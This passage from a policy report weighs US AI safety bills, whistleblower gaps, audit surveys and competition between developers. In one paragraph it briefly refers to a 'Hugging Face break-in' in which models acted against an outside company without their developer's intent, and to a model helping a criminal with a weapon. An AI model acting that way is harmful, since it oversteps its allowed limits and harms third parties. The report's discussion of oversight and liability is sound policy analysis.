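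Whistleblower protection has a similar gap. The engrossed text protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, so a researcher fired for talking to one might have to rely on other laws. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally, and must share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. A quarterly schedule is too slow for the tester in the example, whose company is about to launch.

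### The SAFE AI Act and its rivals

Members of Congress have proposed stronger levers. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, and Targeted News Service reports that they released a discussion draft on 2 December. It is not law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe its main provisions:

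- government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release;
- models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release;
- developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties;
- a federal AI testing center could limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight.

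These provisions would fix several weaknesses of the current arrangements. A company couldn't end a government evaluator's access, and whoever had the power to stop a model would have staff who had tested it. Testing before internal use would cover a period that state laws mostly handle through written summaries.

The liability provision fits the Hugging Face break-in well, since the models acted against an outside company in a way their developer had not intended. It fits less obviously when a criminal asks a model for help with a weapon and the model complies. Unless Congress also requires insurance or minimum assets, a developer's liability will still be limited to what the company owns.

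Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is timing. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start after 18 months. Even if the bill became law on 1 January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, six months after Illinois's audit requirement.

Two other bills would rely on independent organizations to test models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. An earlier draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. A year-long violation could have cost up to $365 million, or about two days of Anthropic's revenue.

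Some legislators favor lawsuits or prosecution. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by several senators for criminal as well as civil liability. Shavell noted that prison can deter executives even when their company can't pay.

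### What experts prefer

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to rank these eight levers against one another. The closest is from late 2024, when Risto Uuk and colleagues published the views of 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Three stood out: reporting incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. In a survey that Schuett and colleagues published in 2023, 98 percent of 51 experts agreed that leading AI companies should commission outside audits of their models.

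These results support outside evaluation, and legislators have also moved toward it. But experts who call audits effective may be imagining audits in which the auditor has full access and someone acts on the findings. The surveys provide little evidence on what happens when a company restricts that access, or on how audits compare with changes to executives' pay.

In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders in a letter that audits must be mandatory and independent. The groups argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow (ARI, 2026).

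### If one company goes first

A careful company may also lose business to a less careful one. In the release example, most of the $2 billion cost of waiting comes from customers who would go to the rival. If the company waits and its rival launches a model with the same fault, the company loses the money and the public is hardly safer. After a few such losses, the company may drop its test period or have too little influence for its caution to matter.

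If a law bound both companies, neither could take the other's customers during the delay, so waiting might cost each only $300 million in postponed revenue. That is well below the $1.8 billion of expected losses the fix prevents, so the owners would now choose to wait. State laws can have some of this effect nationally. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three similar state laws have in effect set a national standard, because frontier developers operate in all three states. But these laws don't bind a foreign developer that stays out of those states.

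Developers also try to influence what the law will require. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. A company can sincerely want its rivals to be regulated and still prefer rules that place little burden on itself.

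Competition makes test periods and staged releases the hardest changes for a developer to keep up alone, because they take time with every model. Giving the head of safety the right to stop a release causes no delay until someone uses it, and protecting whistleblowers poses little risk to a company with little to hide. A developer could adopt both of these changes without waiting for its rivals or for Congress.
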